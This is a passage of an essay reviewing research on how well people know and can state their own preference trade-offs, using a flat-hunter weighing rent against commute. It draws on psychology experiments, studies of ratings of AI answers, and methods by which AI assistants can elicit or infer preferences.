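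The flat-hunter has little practice at choosing flats but a lot at commuting. Someone who has stood on the same train every morning for six years probably has a firm view about spending another 20 minutes on it, one that doesn't depend on how the assistant phrases the question. They may have no settled view about a roof terrace, because they have never had one.

The experiments on range give some support to this distinction. Monat describes six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron. In five of them, people's weights did not change with the range. The exception used arbitrary scales of leadership and interpersonal skill, which participants could not relate to anything they knew, so they relied on the list. In the other five, participants seem to have already had some idea of importance.

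### Options that stand in no exact ratio

A person can also know both options well and still have no exact rate. Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that two options can be *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. The usual test is to improve one option slightly. Suppose the flat-hunter can't rank flats A and B. If the two were equal, taking 10 euros off the rent of flat A would make it better. If the flat-hunter still can't rank them after the rent cut, they were not equal.

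Raz thought that refusing to name a rate can be part of how people value something. A person who won't put a price on a month away from their spouse values the marriage partly by refusing to treat it as something to trade for money, so the refusal isn't a failure to calculate. A flat-hunter may feel the same about living near a sick parent. If an assistant insists on a figure, the person may give one they would never stand by.

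Ruth Chang thinks such options can still be compared. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, but they weren't equally creative either. Mozart was, however, clearly more creative than Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad painter. Chang imagines Talentlessi improving in tiny steps until he is as good as Michelangelo. She holds that no one step could make two comparable artists incomparable, and concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable. She says they are "on a par", which is a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

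The philosopher John Broome explains this more simply by saying that "better than" is vague, like "bald". There may be no fact about whether flat A is better than flat B, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Or one flat may be better for the flat-hunter, but they don't know which. For rent against commute, vagueness or ignorance seems more likely than a deep incommensurability, because people exchange money for time whenever they take a taxi.

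An assistant can handle all these cases by working with a range of rates. Suppose the flat-hunter is sure only that a minute is worth between 7 and 12 euros. Flat A is better than flat B at rates below 10 euros and worse at rates above it, so the range doesn't determine which is better. Taking 10 euros off flat A's rent moves the dividing line to 10.50 euros, still within the range, which is why a small improvement doesn't settle the choice.

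The range does rule out flat C, at 1,200 euros and 35 minutes. It costs 100 euros more than flat A and saves only 5 minutes, which works out at 20 euros a minute. Flat B costs another 100 euros but saves 15 more minutes, at less than 7 euros a minute. The assistant can drop flat C and leave the flat-hunter to choose between the other two.

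## How well people know their own weightings

The flat-hunter who says that a minute of commuting is worth between 7 and 12 euros could be wrong about their own priorities. They might keep choosing flats as if a minute were worth 4. Psychologists have tested claims like this for decades. In some studies people knew almost nothing about their own weightings, and in others their reports closely matched their choices. The results depend a lot on what people were asked to report.

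### Setting stated weights beside fitted ones

The usual method is *policy capturing*. A person judges many cases, and a researcher uses statistical regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements. The researcher then compares these weights with the ones the person states.

Suppose the flat-hunter scores 60 flats from 0 to 100. In a regression on those scores, each extra euro of rent lowers the score by 0.05 points and each extra minute of commute lowers it by 0.4. A minute therefore counts as much as 8 euros (0.4 / 0.05). If the flat-hunter says a minute is worth 15 euros, their stated weighting differs from the one implied by their scores. The method works best with invented flats, because in real listings the nearer flats are usually more expensive, which makes it hard to separate the effects of commute and rent.

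Policy capturing is closely tied to the psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model*. He thought that people often can't perceive a quality directly and have to infer it from cues, as someone at a viewing might infer quiet from thick windows and a side street. *Error Parsing* explains control, the model's term for how consistently a person uses the cues. A flat-hunter who gives the same flat 70 points on Saturday morning and 50 after a bad day at work has low control, and weights fitted to their scores will be rough.

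People may know their own priorities even when their stated weights differ from the fitted ones. Rakow (2014), in *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, describes the comparison as one between two attempts to recover a person's policy, one by statistics and one by asking, and either can go wrong. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, add that the cues the researcher measured may differ from the qualities the person was talking about.

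Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed the early studies in 1971 and found that people consistently overstated how much weight they gave to minor cues and understated how far they relied on one or two major ones. Roger Shepard had suggested in 1964 that people make this error because they remember having attended to each factor at some time, but don't notice that they rarely consider more than one or two at once.

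Someone looking for a flat might tell an assistant that rent and commute count for 30% each, and light and a balcony for 20% each, even though rent and commute determine nearly all their choices. If the assistant took the percentages literally, it would accept too high a rent to get a balcony.

In *Some Conditions Affecting the Utility of Subjectively Weighted Models in Decision Making*, regression also reproduced people's judgements better than their stated weights did. Some advantage was expected because regression picks the weights that best fit those judgements. But when a person's stated policy amounted to adding up the cues, its predictions were much the same as the regression's.

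### Explanations that an outsider could have given

The best-known case against self-knowledge is *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which argues that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. On this account, people who are asked why they chose something work out what would plausibly cause such a choice. Nisbett and Wilson were extending Polanyi's claim that people know more than they can tell when they added that "we sometimes tell more than we can know".

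In one study, 52 passers-by in a shop were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

Nisbett and Bellows tested whether people can explain their own judgements better than an outsider could. Women read a long application for a job as a counsellor. The researchers varied five details, such as whether the applicant had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk and whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers judged the applicant and reported how each detail had affected their judgements. People who had not read the application guessed what effect such details would have.

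The readers' reports correlated at 0.94 with the real effects for judgments of the applicant's intelligence, and the outsiders' guesses correlated at 0.98. For how much the readers liked her, their reports correlated at −0.31, and they were also close to useless for how sympathetic or flexible she seemed. In every case, the readers and the outsiders gave very similar answers. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that both groups were using the same common theories, which happened to be right about intelligence. They proposed that an accurate report should count as self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

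Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations where they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied being influenced by an item's position because they didn't want to look silly. A participant who named some other influence may have been right that it mattered more than the one being tested.

Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that the "real effects" were differences between groups. A woman who read about the spilled coffee never saw the application without it, so she could not observe the difference in herself. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers in the stocking study treated the causes of a decision as the target of introspection, when the proper target is the process of deciding. A shopper could be aware of comparing the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed better.

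The stocking study shows that people will give a plausible reason for a choice even when that reason could not have decided it. But it, too, has little to do with weightings, because the four pairs were identical and shoppers had nothing to trade off.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) studied a situation much closer to the flat-hunter's in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They recruited 300 people for each of three studies, two of them about homes to rent. In those two, each person made 100 choices between two homes that differed on nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. They then reported how much weight they had given each attribute.

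The researchers correlated each person's stated weights with the fitted ones. The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes, 0.86 in the other, and 0.57 in a third study, where people chose between real films and had to watch a trailer for one of their choices. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, so they could get a perfect correlation just by naming it. Without these people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

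The study also included the comparison that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Outsiders saw all of one person's choices and tried to work out that person's weights, with a bonus for accuracy. Morris and colleagues found that the outsiders' correlations were lower than the choosers' own by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. The choosers must have known something that their choices did not reveal. Even a group of 147 decision researchers had underestimated the choosers, predicting an average correlation of 0.44 for the homes.

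People were worse at describing how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Across the studies, only 40% of people had weighed all the attributes as the additive model assumes. Morris and colleagues think that earlier research misjudged self-knowledge partly because it fitted that model to everyone. For example, someone who always takes the cheaper home has no rate in euros per minute to report, at least for homes like those on offer.

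These results are the best evidence that people can know their own weightings, but the conditions were favourable. Participants knew from the start to pay attention to how they chose, had just made 100 choices, and had a list of the nine attributes in front of them. Someone looking for a flat who writes a prompt before the first viewing has none of this help. They may forget to mention traffic, even if they would report its weight accurately once they saw it on a list.

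### Defending a choice nobody made

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people to explain their choice. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected instead. People noticed at most about a quarter of the switches. When they didn't notice, they explained why they preferred the face they had been given, and some mentioned a feature that only that face had, such as earrings. The researchers called this *choice blindness*.

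The researchers later set up a tasting stand in a supermarket, where 180 shoppers chose between two jams and between two teas. The jars had two compartments, so the researchers could secretly swap the contents before a second tasting. Shoppers noticed no more than a third of the swaps, even with pairs as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. In a 2012 survey on moral questions, the researchers reversed two of each person's answers. When asked about the answers afterwards, 69% of people accepted at least one of the reversed statements.

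These results show that a fluent reason is poor evidence of why someone chose as they did, or even that they made the choice at all. They don't prove that the first choice was arbitrary, since a person can prefer cinnamon-apple but trust the stranger holding the jar and not pay much attention. If the flat-hunter saved flat B by tapping the wrong listing and an assistant asked what they liked about it, they might answer "the short commute", and the assistant would store a reason for a choice they never made.

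The mistake can also affect later choices. Johansson and colleagues reported in 2014 that when people chose between the same faces again, they were more likely to prefer the one they had been led to think they had picked.

### What giving reasons does to a choice

Asking people for reasons before they choose may change their choice. In 1991, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had 49 students taste five strawberry jams that experts for the magazine *Consumer Reports* had ranked 1st, 11th, 24th, 32nd and 44th. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one. Their ratings correlated with the experts' ranking at 0.11, compared with 0.55 for the students who did not write reasons.

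It is not obviously a mistake for students to disagree with experts about jam they would eat themselves. Wilson, Schooler and others addressed this problem in a 1993 study by asking students how satisfied they were some time after making a choice. Students chose a poster to take home, either an art print by a painter such as Monet or a humorous picture. Of those who simply chose, 5% took a humorous poster, compared with 36% of those who had to give reasons first. About three weeks later, the students who had given reasons were less happy with their posters than the others.

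Wilson and his colleagues thought that people who have to give reasons come up with the ones that are easiest to put into words, then adjust their preferences to match. It is easier to say what is good about a joke than about a Monet. A flat-hunter who has to justify each choice might likewise start to favour floor area and travel time over a light kitchen that they would have enjoyed every morning.

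In a 1996 study, Gary Levine, Jamin Halberstadt and Robert Goldstone had people judge drawings of faces and found that those who analysed their reasons weighted the features less consistently. If the same is true of ratings given to an AI assistant, requiring a reason with every rating may make the ratings harder to learn from.

The jam and poster studies were small and concerned minor purchases. Wilson and others reported in 1989 that giving reasons changed the attitudes of people who knew little about a topic more than those of people who knew a lot. So asking people for reasons probably does little harm to their view of a train they have taken for six years, but it is riskier with a roof terrace they have never had. An assistant can avoid part of the problem by letting people choose first and explain afterwards, as Morris and colleagues did.

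### What people reward in an AI system's answers

Chen and colleagues applied policy capturing to the answers of AI systems. They reanalysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023, using data from 1,396 people in 35 countries. Each person first moved sliders from 0 to 100 to show how important it was that a model's answers had certain qualities. The analysis used seven of them:

- factual and informative
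- helpful and relevant
- safe
- creative
- well written
- open to several viewpoints
- in line with the person's values

They then held up to seven conversations. At the start of each, up to four models answered the same message, and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. After the conversation, the person rated how well their favourite answer had done on each quality and how much each quality had mattered in choosing it.

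The researchers measured 12 features of the 29,347 answers by computer. Seven were stand-ins for the qualities on the sliders, such as the number of cautious phrases for safety. The other five had no slider and included length, lists and headings, and phrases typical of a refusal. They compared answers only with other answers to the same message, so that differences between requests would not distort the weights.

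| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| H1: People who call a quality important give more weight to its stand-in | Not supported. The average effect was 0.09 rating points, too small to distinguish from zero |
| H2: Ratings are also related to features the sliders left out | Supported. Length had the strongest association of all |
| H3: Experience with language models affects how well priorities match ratings | No detectable difference. The researchers treated this question as exploratory |
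| H4: The reasons people give follow how they perceived an answer more than its measured features | Supported. The association was 0.55 for perceptions, and below 0.05 for features |
| H5: A person's other conversations predict their choices better than their stated priorities do | Limited support, in one of six comparisons |

Answers that were one standard deviation longer (a typical difference among answers to the same message) scored 5.56 points higher. Answers that were one standard deviation more relevant to the message scored 3.69 points higher, and those with one standard deviation more cautious phrases scored almost the same.

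The result for H1 may reflect poor measures of safety and factuality rather than poor self-knowledge. Someone might say safety matters a great deal yet give no extra credit to cautious answers, but the number of cautious phrases in an answer had almost no relation to how safe people thought it was. Counting numbers and capitalised words was no better as a measure of how factual an answer seemed to them. People instead found longer answers more factual.

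Chen and colleagues therefore tried measuring each model by how other participants had perceived it, for example how safe they had found its answers. People who ranked safety as a high priority did tend to give higher ratings to the models that others had found safe. When the researchers tested this measure and the stand-ins together, the average effect across the seven qualities was 0.85 points for this measure and 0.00 for the stand-ins.

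The effect disappeared when each priority was deliberately matched with the wrong quality, such as safety with creativity, so it wasn't just a general liking for good models.

The paper considers four explanations for the weak link between stated priorities and ratings, and more than one could be true.

If people had limited insight into what they valued, the link should have stayed weak even with a measure that matches how they perceive answers, but it became stronger. A proper test would also need reliable weights for each person, which the researchers could not get from the data. When they estimated each person's weights separately from two halves of that person's conversations, the two sets correlated at only 0.02 on average.

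The data most favour mismatched measures as the explanation. The link strengthened as the stand-in measures got closer to what people perceive, as we would expect if those measures were the problem.

The measure of how others perceived a model is an average over many people and answers, so it is steadier than a feature of one answer. It also includes only answers that somebody had picked as their favourite. This may explain part of the improvement, but the study cannot show how much.

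People gave more weight to length in conversations about controversial topics and when their own message was long, so no single weight could describe how much length mattered across contexts.

Limited self-insight is therefore not needed to explain the result, though the study doesn't rule it out. The researchers did not include the comparison of measures in their original plan and call it exploratory, so it needs confirming with another dataset.

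People's specific requests were more informative than their slider settings about how much weight they gave length. A program searched their written feedback for complaints such as "too long" or "not detailed enough", though it missed about four in five of the requests that a human reader found. People who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings, even when the researchers counted only requests from earlier conversations. Knowing which of the seven qualities a person ranked highest added no detectable information about the weight they gave length.

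People looking for a flat may convey their priorities better by describing their reaction to a particular flat than by naming what matters most to them. An assistant can't tell from "Comfort matters most to me" whether the person minds stairs, but it can from "the third floor without a lift was too much".

The close match between reasons and perceptions in H4 is harder to interpret. A person who says "I chose this because it was helpful" may be accurately reporting an impression. But people gave both their reasons and their perceptions after the conversation, so they may also have adjusted one to fit the other, as people do when they defend choosing a face they actually rejected.

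People's weights differed in a stable way, most of all for length, but these differences barely helped to predict what an individual would prefer. A model that treated everyone alike ordered 65.8% of answer pairs correctly. Personal information added at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better general model added 1.11. Six conversations per person were too few to estimate anyone's weights well. The answers also came from late-2023 models and were capped in length, so people may weigh length differently now that models can write much more.

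### Picking out your own policy

Most of these studies asked people to describe their policies, either as numbers or as reasons. Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty gave students the easier task of recognizing their own. They captured each student's policy, then showed each student a set of policies and asked which one was theirs. Many could pick out their own, even though earlier research had concluded that people had poor insight into their policies. Reilly and Doherty first reported this in 1989 and followed it up with further experiments in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992).

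One explanation is that stating weights takes an extra skill. The flat-hunter has to turn a sense of what matters into percentages that add up to 100, which few people practise. To recognise their policy, they only have to notice that "gives up almost anything for a short commute" describes them better than "always takes the cheapest".

*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* tested whether 32 British family doctors could pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated themselves than those the researchers had derived statistically from their decisions. This doesn't show that either kind was easy to recognise.

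A flat-hunter who can't describe how they choose may still correctly pick out "pays up to 8 euros a minute, and refuses anything over 45 minutes" as the description of their own choices. As with the ground-floor flats, the priority can be stated once someone else has found the words.

People can pick out their own policy without knowing every weight in it. Someone might recognize theirs because it is the only one that ignores the balcony, without knowing whether the weight for the commute is right. A policy is also easier to pick out when the others come from people with very different priorities than when everyone wants roughly the same flat.

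People can agree with a description of their priorities without recognising it as their own. In the choice-blindness experiments, people were given one account of what they had chosen and mostly accepted it, whereas Reilly and Doherty's students had to pick out their own policies from among other people's. If an assistant tells the flat-hunter "you care most about quiet" and gets a yes, it has learned very little, because the flat-hunter might also have said yes to "you care most about light". It would learn more by offering both descriptions, along with a few others that fit the same choices about equally well, and asking which is closest.

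## Finding the words with help

Somebody has to write the descriptions before the flat-hunter can pick the one that fits them best. A friend who comes to the viewings can sometimes write them, as with the ground-floor flats. Language models can now write them from records of what people have done, and several experiments have tested how well they do it.

### Writing down what expert tutors do

One of these experiments concerns a skill rather than a preference. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* looks at how maths tutors respond to pupils' mistakes. It uses 700 real tutoring conversations with primary-school pupils, each ending in a wrong answer. Each conversation has two replies, the one a novice tutor gave at the time and the one an expert would have given.

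The researchers had also interviewed four expert tutors about how they decide what to say. They turned the answers into three steps: work out what kind of error it is, choose a strategy, and identify the intention behind it. The last two steps each came with a list of about ten options, such as giving a hint or simplifying the question.

GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, then had to work out the experts' thinking from 320 of the conversations. It wrote guidance for the tutor in eight steps, including acknowledging the pupil's effort at the start and later asking questions that lead the pupil to the mistake. For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote one set of guidance without seeing any conversations and another based on the conversations but limited to three steps.

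The researchers recruited people who had never tutored maths and gave them one of the four sets of guidance or none. The final samples contained 456 novices, who each replied to up to five mistakes. GPT-4o rated the replies from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring. The table shows how far the novices' average scores fell short of the experts' scores on the same mistakes.

| Guidance | Novices | Points behind the experts |
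|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 0.84 |
| Three steps from the interviews with experts | 87 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o's steps, written without conversations | 85 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, limited to three | 94 | 0.46 |
| GPT-4o's steps from conversations, no limit | 91 | −0.09 |

Novices with the unrestricted guidance scored about as well as the experts, although given the margin of error, they could have been 0.6 points behind. These novices scored 0.52 points higher than those who used the interview steps. In a separate test, GPT-4o wrote the replies, and those it wrote with the unrestricted guidance scored 0.25 points higher than those it wrote with the interview steps and 0.68 points higher than the experts' own.

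For this task, the results refute both the claim that no words can state what the experts know and the claim that nothing can convey it, at least for the part of their skill that the ratings measure. The novices without guidance saw the same three worked examples as everyone else, so the written explanations made the difference.

The results also give some support to the claim that experts cannot state their knowledge unaided, but less than the paper's title suggests. When GPT-4o had to fit its guidance into three steps, novices did no better with it than with the experts' three steps. The experts may have been able to put more into words than the three-step format allowed.

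The advantage over the interview steps was also mostly in kindness, with a gain of 0.82 points for caring and no detectable difference in usefulness. About 60% of the replies written with the unrestricted guidance opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The experts' framework includes encouragement as one possible strategy, but a novice can't learn from a list of options how much encouragement matters compared with giving a hint. If the experts encourage pupils nearly every time, their list left out something like the weight they give to encouragement.

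Tutors can find advice about being kind without a language model, however. GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall when it used general tips from a college's page for trainee tutors as when it used its own guidance. The replies based on the college's tips were more caring but less useful.

GPT-4o was an odd choice of judge because it was rating replies based on guidance it had written. The researchers therefore asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate a sample of 40 replies. Their rankings agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's (the correlation was 0.71 overall, 0.79 for caring and 0.54 for usefulness). Using a model from another company as the judge gave similar results. But no pupils saw the new replies, so nobody knows whether the replies would have helped them learn more maths.

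The method also needs a capable model and enough examples. Claude 3 Haiku, an older, weaker model, wrote guidance that did not improve its replies. GPT-4o's guidance was unreliable when it had only one to three conversations to learn from. The flat-hunter can't supply hundreds of past decisions, and other people's decisions would show only what flat-hunters have in common.

### Naming the reasons behind a choice

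A single choice rarely shows the reason for it. Someone who picks flat B may have wanted the shorter commute, the lift or the blue kitchen. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the small classes mattered, and nobody would guess that alphabetical order did. A standard statistical model of preferences lacks this common-sense knowledge of which reasons are plausible.

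In their experiments, a program first turns the description of each option into 4,096 numbers. The standard model would give every number a weight and add up the results to get a score. It then predicts choices like this:

chance of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and a one-point lead raises an option's chance to 73%. Twenty choices are far too few to determine 4,096 weights, and nobody could interpret the weights anyway.

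Wojtowicz and colleagues replace them with ten weights that have names, which a program finds as follows:

1. A language model looks at 100 pairs of options and writes five reasons for choosing each option.
2. It groups the reasons into themes and condenses these into ten dimensions, with a name and a description of each end. For films they include emotional depth, humour and suspense. For moral dilemmas they include privacy and respect for tradition.
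3. It compares options two at a time on each dimension, and the program turns these comparisons into scores.
4. A regression works out how to calculate each score from the 4,096 numbers, so that the program can place new options on the same dimensions.

People can then correct what the model infers. After each choice, the program shows three provisional conclusions, such as "You aren't into action intensity". In one version, people keep or remove each conclusion. In the other, they move it to any of five levels, from "prefer to skip" to "love".

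The program looks for the ten weights that make this total as small as possible:

misfit with the choices + (λ/2 × sum of the squared weights) + (μ/2 × squared distance from the edits)

The middle term discourages extreme weights. The last term pulls the weights towards what the person said when correcting the model, and a larger μ strengthens this pull. Whoever sets μ therefore decides how far to trust people's corrections over their choices.

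Wojtowicz and colleagues registered their hypotheses and then tested the method in two experiments. In one, 450 people judged which of two actions in a moral dilemma was more ethical or understandable. In the other, 449 people chose which of two films they would rather watch. Each participant made 20 choices. To measure accuracy, the researchers left out one choice at a time and predicted it from the others.

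| Change to the model | Accuracy on dilemmas | Accuracy on films |
|---|---|---|
| Ten named dimensions instead of ten random combinations of the numbers | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Then adding edits, keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points (no detectable effect) |
| Then adding edits, five levels | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The figures are percentage points, and each row of edits compares the model's accuracy before and after the same people's corrections. They are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose λ and μ after the experiment, picking the values that worked best for other participants. With the values the program used during the experiment, the edits added 1.8 and 1.1 points on dilemmas and 0.1 and 0.5 on films, and only the 1.8-point gain was clearly more than chance.

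Even so, the participants only had to react to a sentence about themselves, without thinking of a dimension or putting a number on it. On dilemmas, their reactions gave the model information that their choices had not. This information helped most when the model had few choices to work from, and helped less as it received more. Corrections would therefore help an assistant most early on, when the flat-hunter has seen three flats rather than thirty.

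However, people are not good judges of whether their corrections have helped. In all four groups that made edits, people preferred the profile that included their edits, even the people who kept or removed conclusions about films, whose edits did not improve the predictions. They may simply have liked seeing their own corrections.

The ten dimensions are also the same for everyone, and they come from possible reasons generated by a language model. A flat-hunter who wants to hear church bells can't correct a conclusion about bells if the model's reasons never included them. Any such list may leave something out. But in these experiments, the named dimensions predicted choices at least as well as the ten unnamed ones that captured the most variation between options, so naming the dimensions did not seem to reduce accuracy.

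A written profile still needs numbers. If someone says they "love" quiet and "love" low rent, that doesn't settle which flat they should take when the quiet one costs more. The fitted weights show how the person trades one against the other, so an assistant should store them along with the sentences.

### Questions instead of a blank page

An assistant that has none of a person's choices to learn from can ask questions. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) ran an early test of this with a language model in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*. They called their method *generative active task elicitation* because the model writes each question itself, based on the answers so far.

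They recruited 388 people for three tasks: recommending articles, judging when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and deciding which email addresses a website should accept. Some people wrote a short paragraph about their preferences. Others spent five minutes answering questions from GPT-4, which came in three kinds:

- **Invented cases.** Would you read this article about yoga and mental health?
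- **Yes-or-no questions.** Do you enjoy reading about health?
- **Open questions.** What hobbies do you enjoy, and why?

Everyone then judged a set of new cases, and GPT-4 used either the paragraph or the conversation to estimate how likely each answer was. The conversations gave better predictions than the paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons. Yes-or-no questions did better in every task, although the moral task had too few participants to be sure. People also tended to find answering questions less tiring than writing a paragraph.

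For email addresses, GPT-4's predictions were slightly worse with the paragraphs than with no information. The difference could be chance, but Li and colleagues noticed that some people had written rules they did not follow. One wrote that an address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one ending in .edu. A flat-hunter might write "45 minutes at most" and then take a flat 50 minutes away on a direct train. Asking about a specific flat can reveal such an exception before the assistant discards it.

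The usefulness of questions depends only partly on better predictions, because the person still has to check the result. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people six everyday decisions to make with an assistant that either asked clarifying questions or didn't. Some of the assistant's answers were designed to break a requirement the person had stated. People who were asked questions felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time reviewing the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including wrong ones.

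They were especially likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the questions had covered. Suppose the flat-hunter sets a 45-minute limit on the journey, and the assistant asks whether they would rather travel by tram or by bus. They say tram, and the assistant recommends a flat 55 minutes away by tram. They may miss the mistake because they have just discussed the journey. An assistant that asks questions should therefore show the person's requirements next to its answer and point out any that the answer doesn't meet.

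Which questions an assistant asks matters too. Developers have since trained models to decide when to ask, often on conversations in which another language model plays the user. Jo and colleagues compared two such systems, CollabLLM and Star-Gate. In one of their scenarios, a children's author from France, who writes little English, wants to improve a paragraph. Star-Gate asked about the author's background, interests and social life. When the same author wanted a book proposal in English, neither system asked what the publisher expected. That would have been a much better question, because the publisher might expect a letter, a one-page pitch or a synopsis, and these are written very differently.

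More background information did not always lead to better questions. In another scenario, a student keeps putting off their maths homework. Without further information, CollabLLM generated a question about what made the student lose focus. When the background information included the student's depression and need to graduate that semester, it generated reassurance and general advice about managing tasks, but no question about the cause.

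To decide whether a question is worth asking, Jo and colleagues suggest keeping this total as low as possible:

expected cost of a mistake + λ × cost of asking

Here λ sets how much weight to give the burden of asking, such as the person's impatience. Suppose the assistant would recommend flat A, but the flat-hunter may value each minute saved on the commute at 12 euros a month. Flat B's 20 saved minutes would then be worth 240 euros a month, for 200 euros more in rent. Choosing flat A would leave this person 40 euros a month worse off, or 480 euros over a year. A half-minute question is worth asking to avoid that loss, but it would just be annoying if the choice were between two sandwiches.

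### When the person has not decided yet

All these methods look for a preference the person already has. Jo and colleagues object that people often come to an assistant before they know what they want, and work it out by doing the task. They call the resulting failures "Fantasia interactions", after the Disney film in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to carry water. He has not thought the instruction through, and the broom floods the room by following it.

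As in the experiments with bets, a person may have no preference before being asked. More skilful questioning cannot recover a decision they have not made, though it can help them make one that the assistant then helps shape.

Jo and colleagues describe three ways this can go wrong, and suggest how to measure each:

- **Premature execution** means carrying out a request before the person has worked out what they want. The measure multiplies how firmly the assistant commits itself, how unclear the person still is, and how much revision follows. Suppose an assistant writes a complete letter (1 on a scale from 0 to 1) for someone whose clarity is 0.2, and they spend 30 minutes revising it. The result is 1 × 0.8 × 30, or 24. For someone whose clarity was 0.9, it would be 3.
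- **False satisfaction** is the amount by which someone's satisfaction falls between the end of the conversation and a later date. A person who rates a letter 9 today and 5 next month scores 4.
- **Anchoring** is how closely the final result resembles the assistant's early suggestions.

The anchoring measure has a weakness, since a person may keep an early suggestion after careful thought because it was good. A better test would randomly give people different first suggestions and see whether their final choices differed. False satisfaction is easier to interpret, but measuring it requires asking people again later, which rarely happens. Asking only at the end of a conversation is not enough, because the people Zheng and colleagues studied were more satisfied even though they accepted more errors.

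Li and colleagues looked for signs that GPT-4's questions had changed people's preferences and found none. People who had answered questions judged the new cases much like people who had written a paragraph. This is mildly reassuring, but it compares groups, so it would miss individual changes that cancelled out. Participants also didn't receive a polished draft, which is more likely to anchor someone than a question is.

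The objection is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The work is a position paper, which argues for a direction of research. Its authors wrote the scenarios and judged the two systems' answers themselves, and no users took part.

Many requests also come from people who know what they want. Someone cancelling a gym membership does not need help exploring their goals. Jo and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer quick answers, and that making them reflect can be paternalistic. An assistant needs some way to tell whether a person has already decided.

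### A draft that leaves the decision open

Jo and colleagues propose that the assistant should work out what stage the person has reached and help with that stage. For a piece of writing, the stages might be framing the main idea, outlining and drafting. The assistant would use clues such as how vague the request is and what the person has already written. It would then state its guess and let the person correct it or return to an earlier stage. Jo and colleagues have not tested this with users, but a drafting assistant could plausibly apply it.

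Suppose someone owes one client a report and another a set of slides, both by Friday, and can finish only one. They write, "Draft an email saying I need more time." If the assistant writes a polished apology to the report client, it has chosen which deadline to postpone. The person may send the email because it reads well, without considering whether the slides could wait more easily.

The assistant could instead ask which client the email is for. If the person doesn't know, a more general question about their priorities is unlikely to help. It would be better to show them the two decisions in a concrete form:

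- "You'll have the report on Friday, and the slides will follow on Tuesday."
- "You'll have the slides on Friday, and the report will follow on Tuesday."

The person may realise, when reading these as if about to send one, that the report client has a board meeting on Monday. Like the flat-hunter who discovers that flat B is above a bar, they now have a preference that a question at the start could not have drawn out. Short versions are also easier to reject than a finished email, and showing both together keeps either from becoming the starting point. The person could say which way they are leaning before seeing either.

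Once the person has chosen, the assistant can write the full email and list what it has assumed, such as the new date. The list gives the person something specific to check when, if Zheng and colleagues are right, the person is likely to stop looking closely. The assistant should be slow to save "the slides can wait" as a standing instruction, because the reason for it was a single board meeting. It can ask the following week whether the choice was a good one.

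None of this needs to slow down someone who has already decided. If they answer "The slides client, I rang her this morning", the assistant can write the whole email straight away.

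## Inferring weightings from behaviour

An assistant may not need to ask anything if it can see what the person does. For example, a month of activity on a rental listings site is evidence of how someone weighs rent against commute.

Economists have long inferred preferences from choices. Paul Samuelson set out the idea in 1938 and later called it *revealed preference*. If someone takes one option when they could have had another, they reveal that they prefer the one they took. The method requires no access to their thoughts, but their choices must be consistent. Someone who picks flat A over flat B shouldn't pick B another time when both are available.

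A few choices can put limits on a trade-off rate. If a person pays 200 euros more for flat B than for flat A to save 20 minutes, a minute is worth at least 10 euros to them. If they would choose flat A over flat C, which costs 100 euros more and saves 5 minutes, a minute is worth at most 20 euros. The assistant can then infer a rate between 10 and 20 euros per minute without the person having stated one.

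This fails if the flat-hunter takes flat B on Monday and flat A on Tuesday, because hardly any rate fits both choices. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) call revealed preference an often acceptable approximation, but warn against taking it too far. Someone who fails to reach a goal they could have reached did not necessarily want to fail.

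### Allowing for inconsistent choices

The formula that Wojtowicz and colleagues used to predict choices is a form of the *logistic choice model*, which treats a choice as a matter of probability. Economists have used versions of it since the 1970s, when Daniel McFadden modelled how commuters choose between car, bus and train. Here it needs one more number, b, for how consistently the person follows their own values:

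chance of choosing B = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × advantage of B))

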